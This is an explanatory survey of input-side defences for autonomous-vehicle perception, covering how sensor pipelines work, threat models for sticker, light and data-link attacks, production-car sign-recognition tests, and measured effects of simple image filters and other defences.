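# Defending autonomous-vehicle perception at the sensor input: filtering, cleaning and verifying data before the classifier

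## What is a defence placed before the classifier?

A self-driving car steers and brakes based on the output of neural networks, which use sensor readings to identify what is on the road, such as stop signs and cyclists. That output can be wrong because someone has tampered with the readings or because dirt, fog or glare has degraded them. An input-side defence is a component that changes or checks the sensor data before the car acts on the network's output, without retraining the network. It is described as "before the classifier" because much of the research concerns classifiers, which are networks that name what an image shows. Cars mostly use detectors, which also locate each object, and the same defences can be placed in front of them.

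### From the stop sign to the brake

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security, describes how a camera processes light. When a car's front camera faces a stop sign, daylight reflected from the sign passes through the lens to the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The cells cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny filters covers them. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four cells has one red filter, one blue and two green, but automotive sensors often replace some of these with clear ones. Many sensors read the grid line by line, so they capture different rows of the sign at slightly different moments.

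Circuits on the sensor chip repair defective pixels, reduce noise and, in many automotive cameras, merge several exposures into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image that keeps detail in both glare and shadow. The chip then sends the image over a data link, typically one that follows the Camera Serial Interface 2 (CSI-2) standard. At the other end, an image signal processor (ISP) fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, corrects colour and tone, and scales or crops the result for the software that will use it. This produces the first ordinary colour picture in the process. The detector takes in that picture and returns a box around the octagon, the label "stop sign" and a confidence score. Downstream software also sends control signals back to set the exposure for later frames.

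A small experiment by Kühr and colleagues suggests how much the early stages matter. They placed a real stop sign 10 metres from a test camera, and the detector found it with a score of 0.9996. When they shone a laser into the lens, the detector missed the sign. Switching on HDR with the laser still shining brought the score back to 0.9895, without any change to the network. But the glare had also made the detector label a building as a train, and that error remained with HDR on, at a score of 0.9672. The experiment used one scene and about 70 dollars' worth of hardware, so it illustrates the idea but proves little about cars.

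The box now passes to the rest of the driving software. In *SoK*, another survey of that type, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace how sensor errors affect the car's movement. A tracking module links boxes from successive frames into one object. A prediction module estimates where moving objects will go, a planner chooses an action, such as stopping at the line, and a controller turns the action into braking. Some errors have no effect on the car's movement. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, so missing a sign in a single frame often does no harm, and a car whose map already contains the stop sign may stop even if it doesn't detect the sign. Errors can also grow. The prediction module may forecast an imminent collision with a phantom car at medium range, and the planner then brakes hard. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, notes that each module relies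 on the previous one being correct. An input-side defence tries to stop the error before any module relies on it.

Data from the other sensors follows a similar route. A LiDAR fires a laser pulse and times the echo. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so the echo from a sign 30 metres away arrives after about 200 billionths of a second. Pulses sent in many directions produce a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one scan, and a network draws boxes around the objects in it. An automotive radar typically sends a radio wave of steadily rising frequency. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing wave is at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Changes in the echo from one sweep to the next give the object's relative speed. Signal processing turns these measurements into a list of detected objects, which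 goes to the same tracker and planner.

Neither sensor helps much with the stop sign. Both can detect a metal plate on a pole, but Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe the camera as the only sensor able to read traffic signs. The sensors do overlap for a pedestrian or a lorry, and then the stage at which the car combines their data matters. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes early fusion (of raw data), mid fusion (of the features a network extracts) and late fusion (of finished decisions). Under early or mid fusion, manipulating one sensor can affect the shared representation before any independent check. Late fusion keeps a separate decision for each sensor, which makes comparison easier but loses some of what the sensors could achieve jointly.

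### Why a network can fail on a normal-looking image

Write f for the network, x for the image and y for the correct label. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the pixels, ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε is the limit on that size, often so small that a person doesn't notice the change. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes but must stay inside a small area.

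Chen and colleagues computed such changes to driving images with full knowledge of a detector. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), a standard score where higher is better, fell from 30.2 to 0.18.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Training shapes a network's behaviour on images that resemble the training set, which are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how networks classify the rest. They used small pictures of 3,072 numbers each and collected images that a network confidently labelled "cat", many of which look like noise to people. By one measure, this set extended in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of any one class vary in roughly 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space,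 then every picture of a dog or a lorry lies close to it, and a small change is enough to make the network label that picture "cat". Across 18 networks, the ones with smaller regions were harder to fool.

That is a correlation on small photographs, and there are competing explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) lists several, including that networks respond too linearly to their input and that they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can flip. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that real data violate key assumptions of the existing geometric theories, and suggests that geometry alone may not be enough. All of these explanations place the weakness in the function the network has learned, so a defence placed in front of the network cannot remove it. Such a defence can only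 make the weak spots harder to reach or detect when someone has reached one.

### Cleaning the input or checking it

Preprocessing applies a function g to every image x, so the network f receives g(x) instead of x and the car acts on f(g(x)). For example, if fine speckle on a stop sign makes the detector report a speed limit, a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours removes much of the speckle but keeps the octagon. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) states the assumption behind all such defences: the manipulation must differ statistically from natural images, for instance by being fine-grained or confined to one spot. The function therefore has nothing to remove when an attack looks like ordinary scenery.

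Preprocessing typically errs by damaging good images. The median filter that removes speckle also smears the lettering on a distant sign. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested six off-the-shelf filters on a model that plans a path from camera images. The images were disturbed by noise, darkness and fog, with no attacker. They measured how far the planned path deviated from the one the model had planned on the clean image. Without a filter, the deviation was 21 to 24 metres (summed in a way that makes it much larger than the gap at a typical point on the path). The best filter reduced it by 0.7 metres on average, which was not statistically significant. Filtering cut the deviation by 9.8 metres in severe cases but added 7.9 metres in mild ones. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, if they sorted the cases by the unfiltered deviation and then measured again.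 Still, mild disturbances are far more common on the road, and they warn against leaving such a filter on all the time.

Verification computes a suspicion score s(x) without changing the image, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. For the stop sign, the score might reflect how abruptly the sign changed between two frames, or whether a sign of that kind makes sense at a junction. Verification can raise a false alarm on an unmanipulated image or miss a manipulated one. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 18 false alarms a minute. An alarm does not identify the sign, so verification needs a fallback, such as slowing down or alerting the driver.

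Chen and colleagues built a verifier that shows the trade-off in numbers. Their system runs a detector alongside a second network that outlines each object, and counts a pair of results as consistent if the two overlap sufficiently and carry the same label. The consistency score is

C = 2·C_det·C_seg / (C_det + C_seg),

where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a partner and C_seg the same share for the outlining network. Low consistency triggers the alarm, so C works as a suspicion score turned upside down. (Strictly, it depends on the outputs of two networks and not on the raw image, but it still acts before the car uses either result.) For the detector they plot, a cut-off of 0.75 would raise false alarms and a cut-off of 0.2 would let attacks through. With the cut-off left open, the score separated clean from attacked images well for most pairs of networks.

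That result has two limitations. First, each manipulation in the main experiment targeted only one of the two networks, so it is unclear what an attacker could achieve by targeting both at once. Second, those manipulations disrupted the whole scene. If the two networks agree on ten objects in a street and an attack deletes only the stop sign from the detector's list, C drops from 1 to about 0.95, far above either cut-off. Chen and colleagues do report that their defence caught a physical patch that hid traffic signs, so the problem is not fatal, but a score averaged over a whole image is poorly suited to protecting a single object.

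A car could combine the two approaches by running the verifier on every frame and the filter only on frames that look bad, which is close to what Priyadershi and Frtunikj recommend.

### Why not fix the network instead?

The main alternative is adversarial training, which changes the network itself. During training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each image, and the network then learns to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, training looks for the network settings θ that minimise the average over the training images of

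max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L measures how wrong the answer is.

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with normally trained ones. Where a figure for exactly the same architecture existed, the adversarially trained models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark. These are general photographs and models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not transfer directly to driving. Newer training methods can also reduce the loss. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports on two networks that work out a location by matching the current view against stored pictures. With plain adversarial training, they lost 9.5 and 6.9 points on ordinary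 images after three passes through the data. With the paper's own variant, they lost 2.2 and 1.4 points at the same stage, and under 5 points at its most robust. Plain training ended up somewhat more robust, but with roughly three times the loss.

An input-side defence appeals to engineers mainly because it avoids retraining the network. Chen and colleagues chose to detect attacks partly because detection needs no adversarial training data. A carmaker that buys its perception network from a supplier may have neither the network's internal settings nor the data to retrain it, but it can still add a filter or a check wherever it has access to the image stream, and update that component on its own schedule. The defence and the network are not fully independent, however. A network tuned to one camera's images may do worse on filtered ones, as the mild cases in *Lost in Fog* suggest, so f needs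 to be tested again with every new version of g. A verifier that leaves x unchanged avoids this problem.

### How the experiments keep score

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated test images that a classifier classifies correctly. For a preprocessing defence, the key measure is how much clean accuracy drops when g is added.

Detectors need a more detailed score because they can miss objects, report ones that aren't there or put them in the wrong place. A box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box by more than a set fraction. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve for one kind of object, and mean average precision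 (mAP) is the mean over all kinds. The undamaged detectors that Chen and colleagues tested scored only around 30 out of 100 on their driving images, but a score of 30 does not mean that a detector misses 70% of the traffic. Since mAP pools thousands of objects, it also barely changes when a detector misses one particular stop sign.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts or frames in which the attack achieves its stated goal, so a defender wants it low. The rate depends on how that goal is defined, and it does not reflect how bad each success was. In *Off the Rails* (2026), three simple image transformations left the success rate of an attack on driving planners at 100% for every planner tested, so a second score was needed to show whether the transformations had reduced the damage at all.

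Robust accuracy, the counterpart of clean accuracy under attack, is the share of images on which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. Because nobody can try every permitted change, researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. A low attack success rate calls for the same caution, especially when the attacker in the experiment did not know about the defence.

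## Who is the attacker, and where does the attack enter?

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what the experimenters allowed the attacker to do. These assumptions form the threat model, which for a car's perception system covers the attacker's goal, where the manipulation enters, what the attacker knows, and the physical limits on the attack.

### Goals, knowledge and physical limits

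An attacker may want to hide a stop sign, so that the detector returns no box, or to make the detector report one on an open road by using a poster or a projected image. They may want the network to mislabel the sign, either as something specific, such as a speed limit, or as anything but a stop sign. They may try to displace an object, for instance by shifting the box around a parked car so that the car appears to be in the lane. Or they may disable the camera by dazzling it. Khan, Islam and Hasan sort 48 published attack studies by much the same goals in their 2026 *SoK*, though they count disabling a sensor as a method rather than a goal.

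The attacker's goal determines what a defence can check. If an attack makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, the car can check the reported box, label and position on the road. An attack that hides a real sign leaves nothing to inspect in the detector's output, so a check has to start from another source, such as the raw image, an earlier frame or a map.

A white-box attacker knows the design of the car's network and all its settings, a gray-box attacker knows part of this (say, the design without the settings), and a black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. Someone with no access to the car's network can still try a transfer attack, which means building the attack on a network of their own, called a surrogate, and hoping that it also works on the car.

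Knowing the network is different from knowing the defence. An adaptive attack is one that takes the defence into account. Against a preprocessing step g, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the network's error after preprocessing,

L(f(g(x + δ)), y).

To beat a verifier, an adaptive attacker must make f give a wrong answer while keeping the suspicion score s(x + δ) below the threshold τ. A white-box attacker who does not know about g is not adaptive, and an experiment with such an attacker only shows how well the defence handles attacks that predate it. The *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes a practical example of an adaptive attack, in which a projector aimed at traffic signs switches its image on and off in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors.

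Physical limits rule out many attacks that work on a computer. A printed pattern, for example, is fixed in advance, but the camera's view of it changes as the car approaches. Zhang and colleagues therefore grade attacks by how precisely the attacker controls the error and how many frames in a row it affects. Kühr and colleagues, in the *SoK* on the camera pipeline, apply ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They rate an attack's feasibility by how much knowledge, expertise and equipment the attacker needs and how close to the car the attacker must be, then combine feasibility with impact into a risk level from 1 to 5. These ratings are judgements based on published papers, and nobody has good figures on how often such attacks happen on real roads.

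### Five ways in

In 41 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the attack manipulates the input before the perception software processes it. These attacks involve very different kinds of access.

**Small changes to every pixel** require digital access, since the attacker has to alter the image data after the camera has measured it. This usually means breaking into the car's computers first. Kühr and colleagues conclude that attacks on these later stages tend to do more damage but are often less feasible because they need this access. One exception scored 4 out of 5 because an expert could carry it out remotely without knowing the network. These changes leave faint noise across the whole picture, including patches of sky that should be nearly uniform. Filters and rebuilding methods target this noise.

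**Patches, stickers and projected light** require only roadside access. A sticker takes little effort to apply and then affects every car that passes. It leaves a bounded area of odd texture that moves with the sign as the car approaches, which a patch detector can look for. Plausibility checks may also help, since a sticker can change a sign's label without changing its shape or its position at a junction. Protecting the sensor does not help, because the camera is recording the scene correctly. Projected light leaves no trace once it is switched off, but it needs suitable lighting and equipment within sight of the target. Among attacks acting in the physical scene, Kühr and colleagues rated every printed pattern and solid object at low or medium risk. The five attacks they rated high all used light, and none required knowledge of the network.

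An attacker can also put a sticker on the camera lens instead of altering each sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) presents a dotted sticker that works this way. But the attacker has to touch the car, and the dots stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Dirt on a lens also stays in place, so a monitor that looks for dirt might detect the sticker too.

**Signals aimed at the sensor** include lasers and infrared light, sound that shakes a lens, radio interference, and false LiDAR or radar echoes. The attacker needs suitable hardware and usually a clear line to a moving target. Range varies widely. Kühr and colleagues rated two acoustic attacks on camera lenses as low risk, partly because they worked only within 10 centimetres. They rated four attacks that use light to exploit the camera's line-by-line readout as high risk, and three of these worked from up to 10 metres.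 Attacks of this kind leave physical traces, such as stripes, saturated areas or echoes that no real object would produce. The natural way to detect these traces is at the sensor itself or by comparison with another sensor. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while published LiDAR and radar attacks mostly assume detailed knowledge of the system.

**Tampering on the data link** means replacing or altering the image between the camera and the computer, which requires access to the wiring. Kühr and colleagues rated the one example they found as low risk despite its major impact, because it required specialised hardware, several experts and a distance of under 10 centimetres. The substituted image may be natural, such as a real recording of an empty junction, which leaves filters and patch finders with nothing to remove. The defender instead has to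 verify the image's origin through authentication, in which the camera attaches to each frame a code that an outsider cannot forge.

**Dirt, glare and weather** can disrupt perception without an attacker. They often leave obvious traces, such as a blurred area that never moves or a loss of contrast across the scene. The main defence is to monitor the sensor's condition and have a fallback. A filter that copes with rain may still fail against an attacker who searches for the network's weakest point. Zhang and colleagues note that fog, heavy rain and snow degrade LiDAR spoofing as well as the LiDAR itself.

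### The stop-sign stickers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017; conference version 2018), made the roadside sticker the standard example. The researchers wanted to know whether an adversarial example would still work across real distances, angles and lighting. They assumed an attacker who cannot touch the car's systems but can alter objects beside the road, and who knows the complete network.

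The researchers built two sign classifiers. One distinguished 17 common American signs and reached 91% accuracy on its test set. The other used a German collection of signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reached 95.7%. An algorithm then computed black and white stickers, shaped like graffiti, to make each network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

In the stationary tests, a camera photographed the sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from about 1.5 to 12 metres. An attempt counted only if the network classified the clean sign correctly from the same position. With abstract sticker shapes, the first network classified the sign as the chosen speed limit in all 15 positions, though sometimes by a narrow margin. In one position, it assigned a confidence of 0.39 to the speed limit and 0.30 to the stop sign. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering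 succeeded in two-thirds of positions. Against the second network, the abstract stickers succeeded in 12 of 15 positions (80%), and the network misclassified the sign as something else in one of the other three.

In the drive-by tests, a smartphone mounted in a car filmed the sign as the car drove towards it from about 75 metres away at up to 32 km/h. The tests used every tenth frame. The stickers made the first network classify the sign as the intended speed limit in 84.8% of these frames, and the second network in 87.5%.

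These results refuted the idea that the messiness of the physical world protects classifiers, but they were weaker evidence about cars, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each image by hand, a job that a car has to leave to a detector. When they made the crop partly random, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the networks still gave some wrong answer in at least 90% of cases. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon raised the objection about detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved version that did attack a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, without access to its network, though success against one system does not show how common the weakness is.

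### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from major brands in the United States and tested only attacks that hide a sign. They presented the work, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

Wang and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had defended the white-box assumption partly by arguing that someone could reverse-engineer a car's network closely enough. Wang and colleagues reply that there is not yet a generally effective way to do this to commercial systems. So they took the three published hiding methods that had transferred between networks in physical tests, reimplemented them because none had public code, and computed each on two surrogate detectors. They put up the resulting stop signs and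 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park in bright sun, and the cars drove past each sign three times at 8 km/h. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The cars displayed every clean sign. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and surrogate, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded every time, for an overall rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks. Both successes were stop-sign attacks on the same car, so the low overall rate understates the risk to that car. The methods that succeeded had published transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, while the method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, so published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work.

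With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about once in 20. The overall pattern is more reliable than a result of zero successes for any single combination. Wang and colleagues estimate that the findings extend to at least a third of cars sold in the United States with sign recognition, but their estimate counts whole brands based on one model each.

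Part of the explanation may be that the cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds, but the systems in these three cars kept the sign until the car had passed its location.

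Such a memory changes what an attack has to achieve. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and suppose that the attack works in each stretch with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, it must work in every stretch. To invent one, it needs to work only once:

- hiding: p^m
- inventing: 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and inventing one 97%, although the average over frames would be 50% for both. Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula in which p varies with distance to recalculate the success of a white-box version of the Eykholt attack, which they had rebuilt to hide the sign. The attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames taken 5 to 10 metres away. When they accounted for memory, their estimate of its success fell to 6.6%.

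Memory cannot fully explain the results, however, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed twice had it. The test speed also matters. The number of stretches is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. Covering 50 metres takes over 20 seconds at the test speed of 8 km/h but less than four at 48 km/h. If t is one second and p is 0.8, the formula puts the chance of hiding the sign below 1% at 8 km/h and above 40% at 48 km/h. These numbers are only illustrative, since successive views of the same sticker are hardly independent, but the low speed probably helped the cars resist the attacks.

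Wang and colleagues point out, but did not test, that a vehicle's memory of signs affects how consistently a defence must work. Against a hiding attack, a defence may need to restore the sign for only a second or so of the approach. Against an invented sign, it has to work throughout the approach, because one lapse puts the false sign into memory. A defence that works in 80% of frames could therefore be very good or nearly useless, depending on the attacker's goal. For mislabelled signs, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which Wang and colleagues leave open.

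The 6.67% may not be permanent, because attackers are also working on patches that transfer between detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch on two detectors and tried it on a third. On one standard image dataset, the third detector's mAP was 32.1 with the patch and 52.1 with a plain white patch, so the pattern accounts for about 20 points of the drop. They also printed the patch and photographed it in real scenes, but they give no success rates for those trials and did not test a production car.

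### Why pixel noise is a poor stand-in for a sticker

Many defences report results against small changes to every pixel, where no value may move by more than ε. A common choice is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A patch follows a different rule:

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p.

Here M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is whatever the attacker can print. Most of the image is unchanged, but a white sticker on a red sign can change some colour values by nearly the full 255 steps. A proof that no change within ε can change the classifier's output does not cover this case. A filter that smooths away faint variation does not remove the sticker either, because it has to preserve bold edges to keep the sign's lettering legible, and the sticker consists largely of bold edges.

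Adversarial noise computed on a digital image tends to lose its effect when it is transferred to a real road scene. Eykholt and colleagues list the obstacles: an attacker cannot control the background behind a sign, the camera may not register very faint changes, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and the viewpoint keeps moving. Designers of physical attacks therefore compute patterns that work across many views. A pattern that still works when it is distant and slightly blurred has already been through something close to a mild smoothing filter.

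This makes digital access hard to defend as a realistic assumption about attacks on the road. An intruder who can write into the car's image memory has little reason to keep the changes faint, because no person is looking at those frames, and could substitute a different picture altogether. Digital tests are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and they can expose a weak defence before physical trials begin. Papers that paste a patch into recorded images to imitate a sticker, rather than assuming a break-in, address a plausible threat but leave out the effects of printing, light and motion. Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world tests.

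The following table lists the points of entry against the main families of defence. Its entries are expectations based on the traces each attack leaves, not measured results.

| Point of entry | Filtering or rebuilding | Finding and removing patches | Protecting sensor or data link | Checking plausibility | Monitoring sensor condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | Best match | No bounded area to find | Authentication helps if the change comes before the check | Only if the output becomes implausible | Changes usually too faint |
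| Patch, sticker or poster in the scene | Weak against bold patterns | Best match | No help: the camera is working correctly | Useful, especially for invented objects | Little help |
| Projected light | Weak | Possible while the light is on | Little help | Useful if the object appears suddenly or has no solid shape | Little help |
| Sticker on the lens | Weak | Possible | Little help | Possible | Useful: the marks stay fixed in the image |
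| Signal aimed at the sensor | May reduce mild noise | Little help | Best match | Useful if another sensor disagrees | Useful against blinding and jamming |
| Tampering on the data link | No help if the image looks natural | No help if the image looks natural | Best match | Useful if other sensors contradict the image | May notice lost or frozen frames |
| Dirt, glare and weather | Partial | May mask small spots | Lens cleaning and HDR help | Possible | Best match, together with a fallback |

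## Do simple image filters stop attacks?

Image filters are the simplest defence to place in front of a network. Researchers have mostly tried median blurring, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and random resizing and padding. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of attacks on automated lane centring, gives the usual reasoning that most adversarial changes are faint pixel-level noise, so an operation that discards or scrambles faint detail should disrupt them. In tests on driving software, filters have helped unevenly against such noise and very little against stickers.

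### How the four filters work

Median blurring replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. Suppose a 3-by-3 window on the red part of a stop sign holds eight values between 198 and 203 and one manipulated value of 40. The median stays at about 200, so the manipulated value disappears. The filter can remove up to four such outliers per window. It leaves the interior of a sticker unchanged, and it does nothing against an even change, because adding 4 to all nine values also adds 4 to the median.

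Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value less precisely. An ordinary image has 256 levels per colour. If the filter reduces these to 8, each new level replaces 32 old ones, and every value is rounded down to the lowest in its group, so 64 to 95 all become 64 and 96 to 127 all become 96. If an attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 104, both values become 96 and the change disappears. But if the attacker changes a pixel from 94 to 98, the original becomes 64 and the altered value becomes 96, so the filter increases the change from 4 to 32.

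If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 4 moves one pixel in eight across a boundary, and the filter turns each of those changes into a change of 32. The average change is therefore still 4. The filter erases the manipulation at most pixels and magnifies it at the rest, so the defense relies on the network being less sensitive to the sparse pattern that remains.

Some versions round to the nearest level instead. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which tried filters on a system that combines the two sensors, uses the formula

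round(x·(2^b − 1)) / (2^b − 1),

where x is the colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 and b is the number of bits. Three bits give 8 levels about 36 apart. The boundaries move, so 94 and 98 now end up at the same level while 89 and 93 do not, but the problem remains.

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, typically most coarsely for the fine patterns because people barely notice them. As *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) points out, attackers also aim for changes that people don't notice, so JPEG may discard part of the manipulation. But as with other rounding, a small change near a rounding boundary can still grow.

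Random resizing and padding scales the image to a random size and places it at a random position in a blank frame. The sign is still recognisable, but the manipulated pixels move to new positions. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested a related method, random cropping and rescaling, and explains that the position of the change affects whether the attack succeeds. This related method averages the network's answers over several random crops, so the network must run once per crop.

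### Filters on a driver-assistance system

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared filters with more expensive defences on two driving tasks. (They are a different team from Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, who built the consistency check between two networks.)

One task was to estimate the distance to the car ahead. Supercombo, a network in Comma.ai's driver-assistance system OpenPilot, did this on recorded drives. The attacks altered only the part of each frame that showed the car ahead. The error was the network's estimate for the attacked frame minus its estimate for the clean one. Positive errors are the dangerous ones because they make the car ahead seem farther away.

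The other task was to find stop signs with YOLOv8, a widely used detector, which the researchers set up to look for nothing else.

The tests of the filters used random noise and four optimised attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the pixels it attacks in a single step, each in the direction that increases the network's error. Auto-PGD repeats such steps and adjusts their size. CAP-Attack, used only for the distance task, updates a patch on the car ahead from frame to frame. The stop-sign tests instead used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues.

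Random noise shifted the distance estimates by at most 0.3 metres. Auto-PGD was the strongest attack at every distance and did by far the most damage within 20 metres, where the car ahead fills more of the picture. The table shows the average error in metres under Auto-PGD.

| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
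| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Diffusion cleaning | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

Randomisation, which covers random resizing, padding and added noise, appears to work very well at close range and very badly beyond 40 metres. With randomisation, the error under harmless random noise was 4.51 metres at close range and −24.18 metres at 60 to 80 metres, almost the same as under Auto-PGD. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the defence itself. Near cars appear farther away and far cars appear nearer, as if the network's estimates all shifted towards roughly 30 metres. A network that always output 30 metres would also be unaffected by attacks, so resistance to attack does not show that the distance estimates are useful.

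Positive and negative errors cancel out when averaged, so an average error of −0.20 metres doesn't show that the individual estimates were accurate.

Median blurring and bit-depth reduction removed most of the error beyond 40 metres but little of it at close range, where the car has the least time to react. The largest reduction from median blurring in Chen and colleagues' table is 8.9 metres, for Auto-PGD within 20 metres, although they write in their discussion that it cut the errors from both FGSM and Auto-PGD by more than 10 metres. Against FGSM, median blurring removed 0.7 metres of error within 20 metres and at most 3.6 metres at any distance, and it increased the error at 20 to 40 metres.

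The stop-sign results are also odd, because Auto-PGD, supposedly the strongest attack, left the detector's mAP at 95.1, while random noise reduced it to 70.5 and FGSM to 72.7. The filters therefore had almost nothing to repair after Auto-PGD. Median blurring raised mAP to 94.6 against the noise and 85.5 against FGSM. No filter made a meaningful difference against the stickers, the only one of these stop-sign attacks designed for a real road. With the stickers, mAP was 89.0 without a filter, 89.5 with median blurring, 89.0 with bit-depth reduction and 87.4 with randomisation.

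Defences that needed more computation did better, but each had drawbacks. Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks cut the close-range error to 5.84 metres and adds no delay while driving. But under plain random noise, the retrained network underestimated distances at 60 to 80 metres by 43 metres on average. Training on a single attack could also make a detector worse against others. One trained only on sticker examples scored 40.8 against FGSM, compared with 72.7 for one without adversarial training. Contrastive learning, a retraining method that teaches a network to treat altered views of the same image alike, brought modest gains.

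Diffusion cleaning, which rebuilds the image with a generative model, gave the best stop-sign scores of the defences tested on the same attacks, from 93.7 against stickers to 99.5 against Auto-PGD. But it took one to two seconds per image, compared with about 20 milliseconds for a filter. At 30 frames a second, 30 to 60 new frames arrive while the software cleans one. Chen and colleagues call that delay unacceptable.

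All these results share one large limitation: the study describes no adaptive attack on the filters or the diffusion model.

### Tests on signs and planners

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compares all four filters with LAMDA, the paper's own method of training sign classifiers with the help of written descriptions. It tests four network designs on two collections of signs, one German and one American, for a total of eight combinations. The attacks imitate patches of light, shadows and printed stickers. The paper reports each filter's best result from several settings.

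The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the eight combinations.

| Filter | Clean signs | Light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | −0.3 | −1.9 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Bit-depth reduction | +0.1 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Median blurring | −2.3 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −3.2 |
| Random resizing and padding | −6.8 | −6.4 | −14.6 | −0.7 |

On average, three of the four filters made the networks worse at reading manipulated signs, and the fourth made little difference. This makes sense for shadows, which are broad, smooth changes. A filter aimed at fine detail has little to remove from them and mainly makes the image somewhat less sharp.

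The filters' effects also varied widely around the averages. On the German signs, JPEG compression raised accuracy against stickers by 8.7 points for one network and lowered it by 9.0 for another. Bit-depth reduction raised accuracy for one network design by 9.0 points on German signs but lowered it by 6.0 on American ones. A carmaker would therefore have to test a filter on its own network and signs to know whether it helps. By contrast, LAMDA improved accuracy against every attack in all eight combinations, but it requires retraining.

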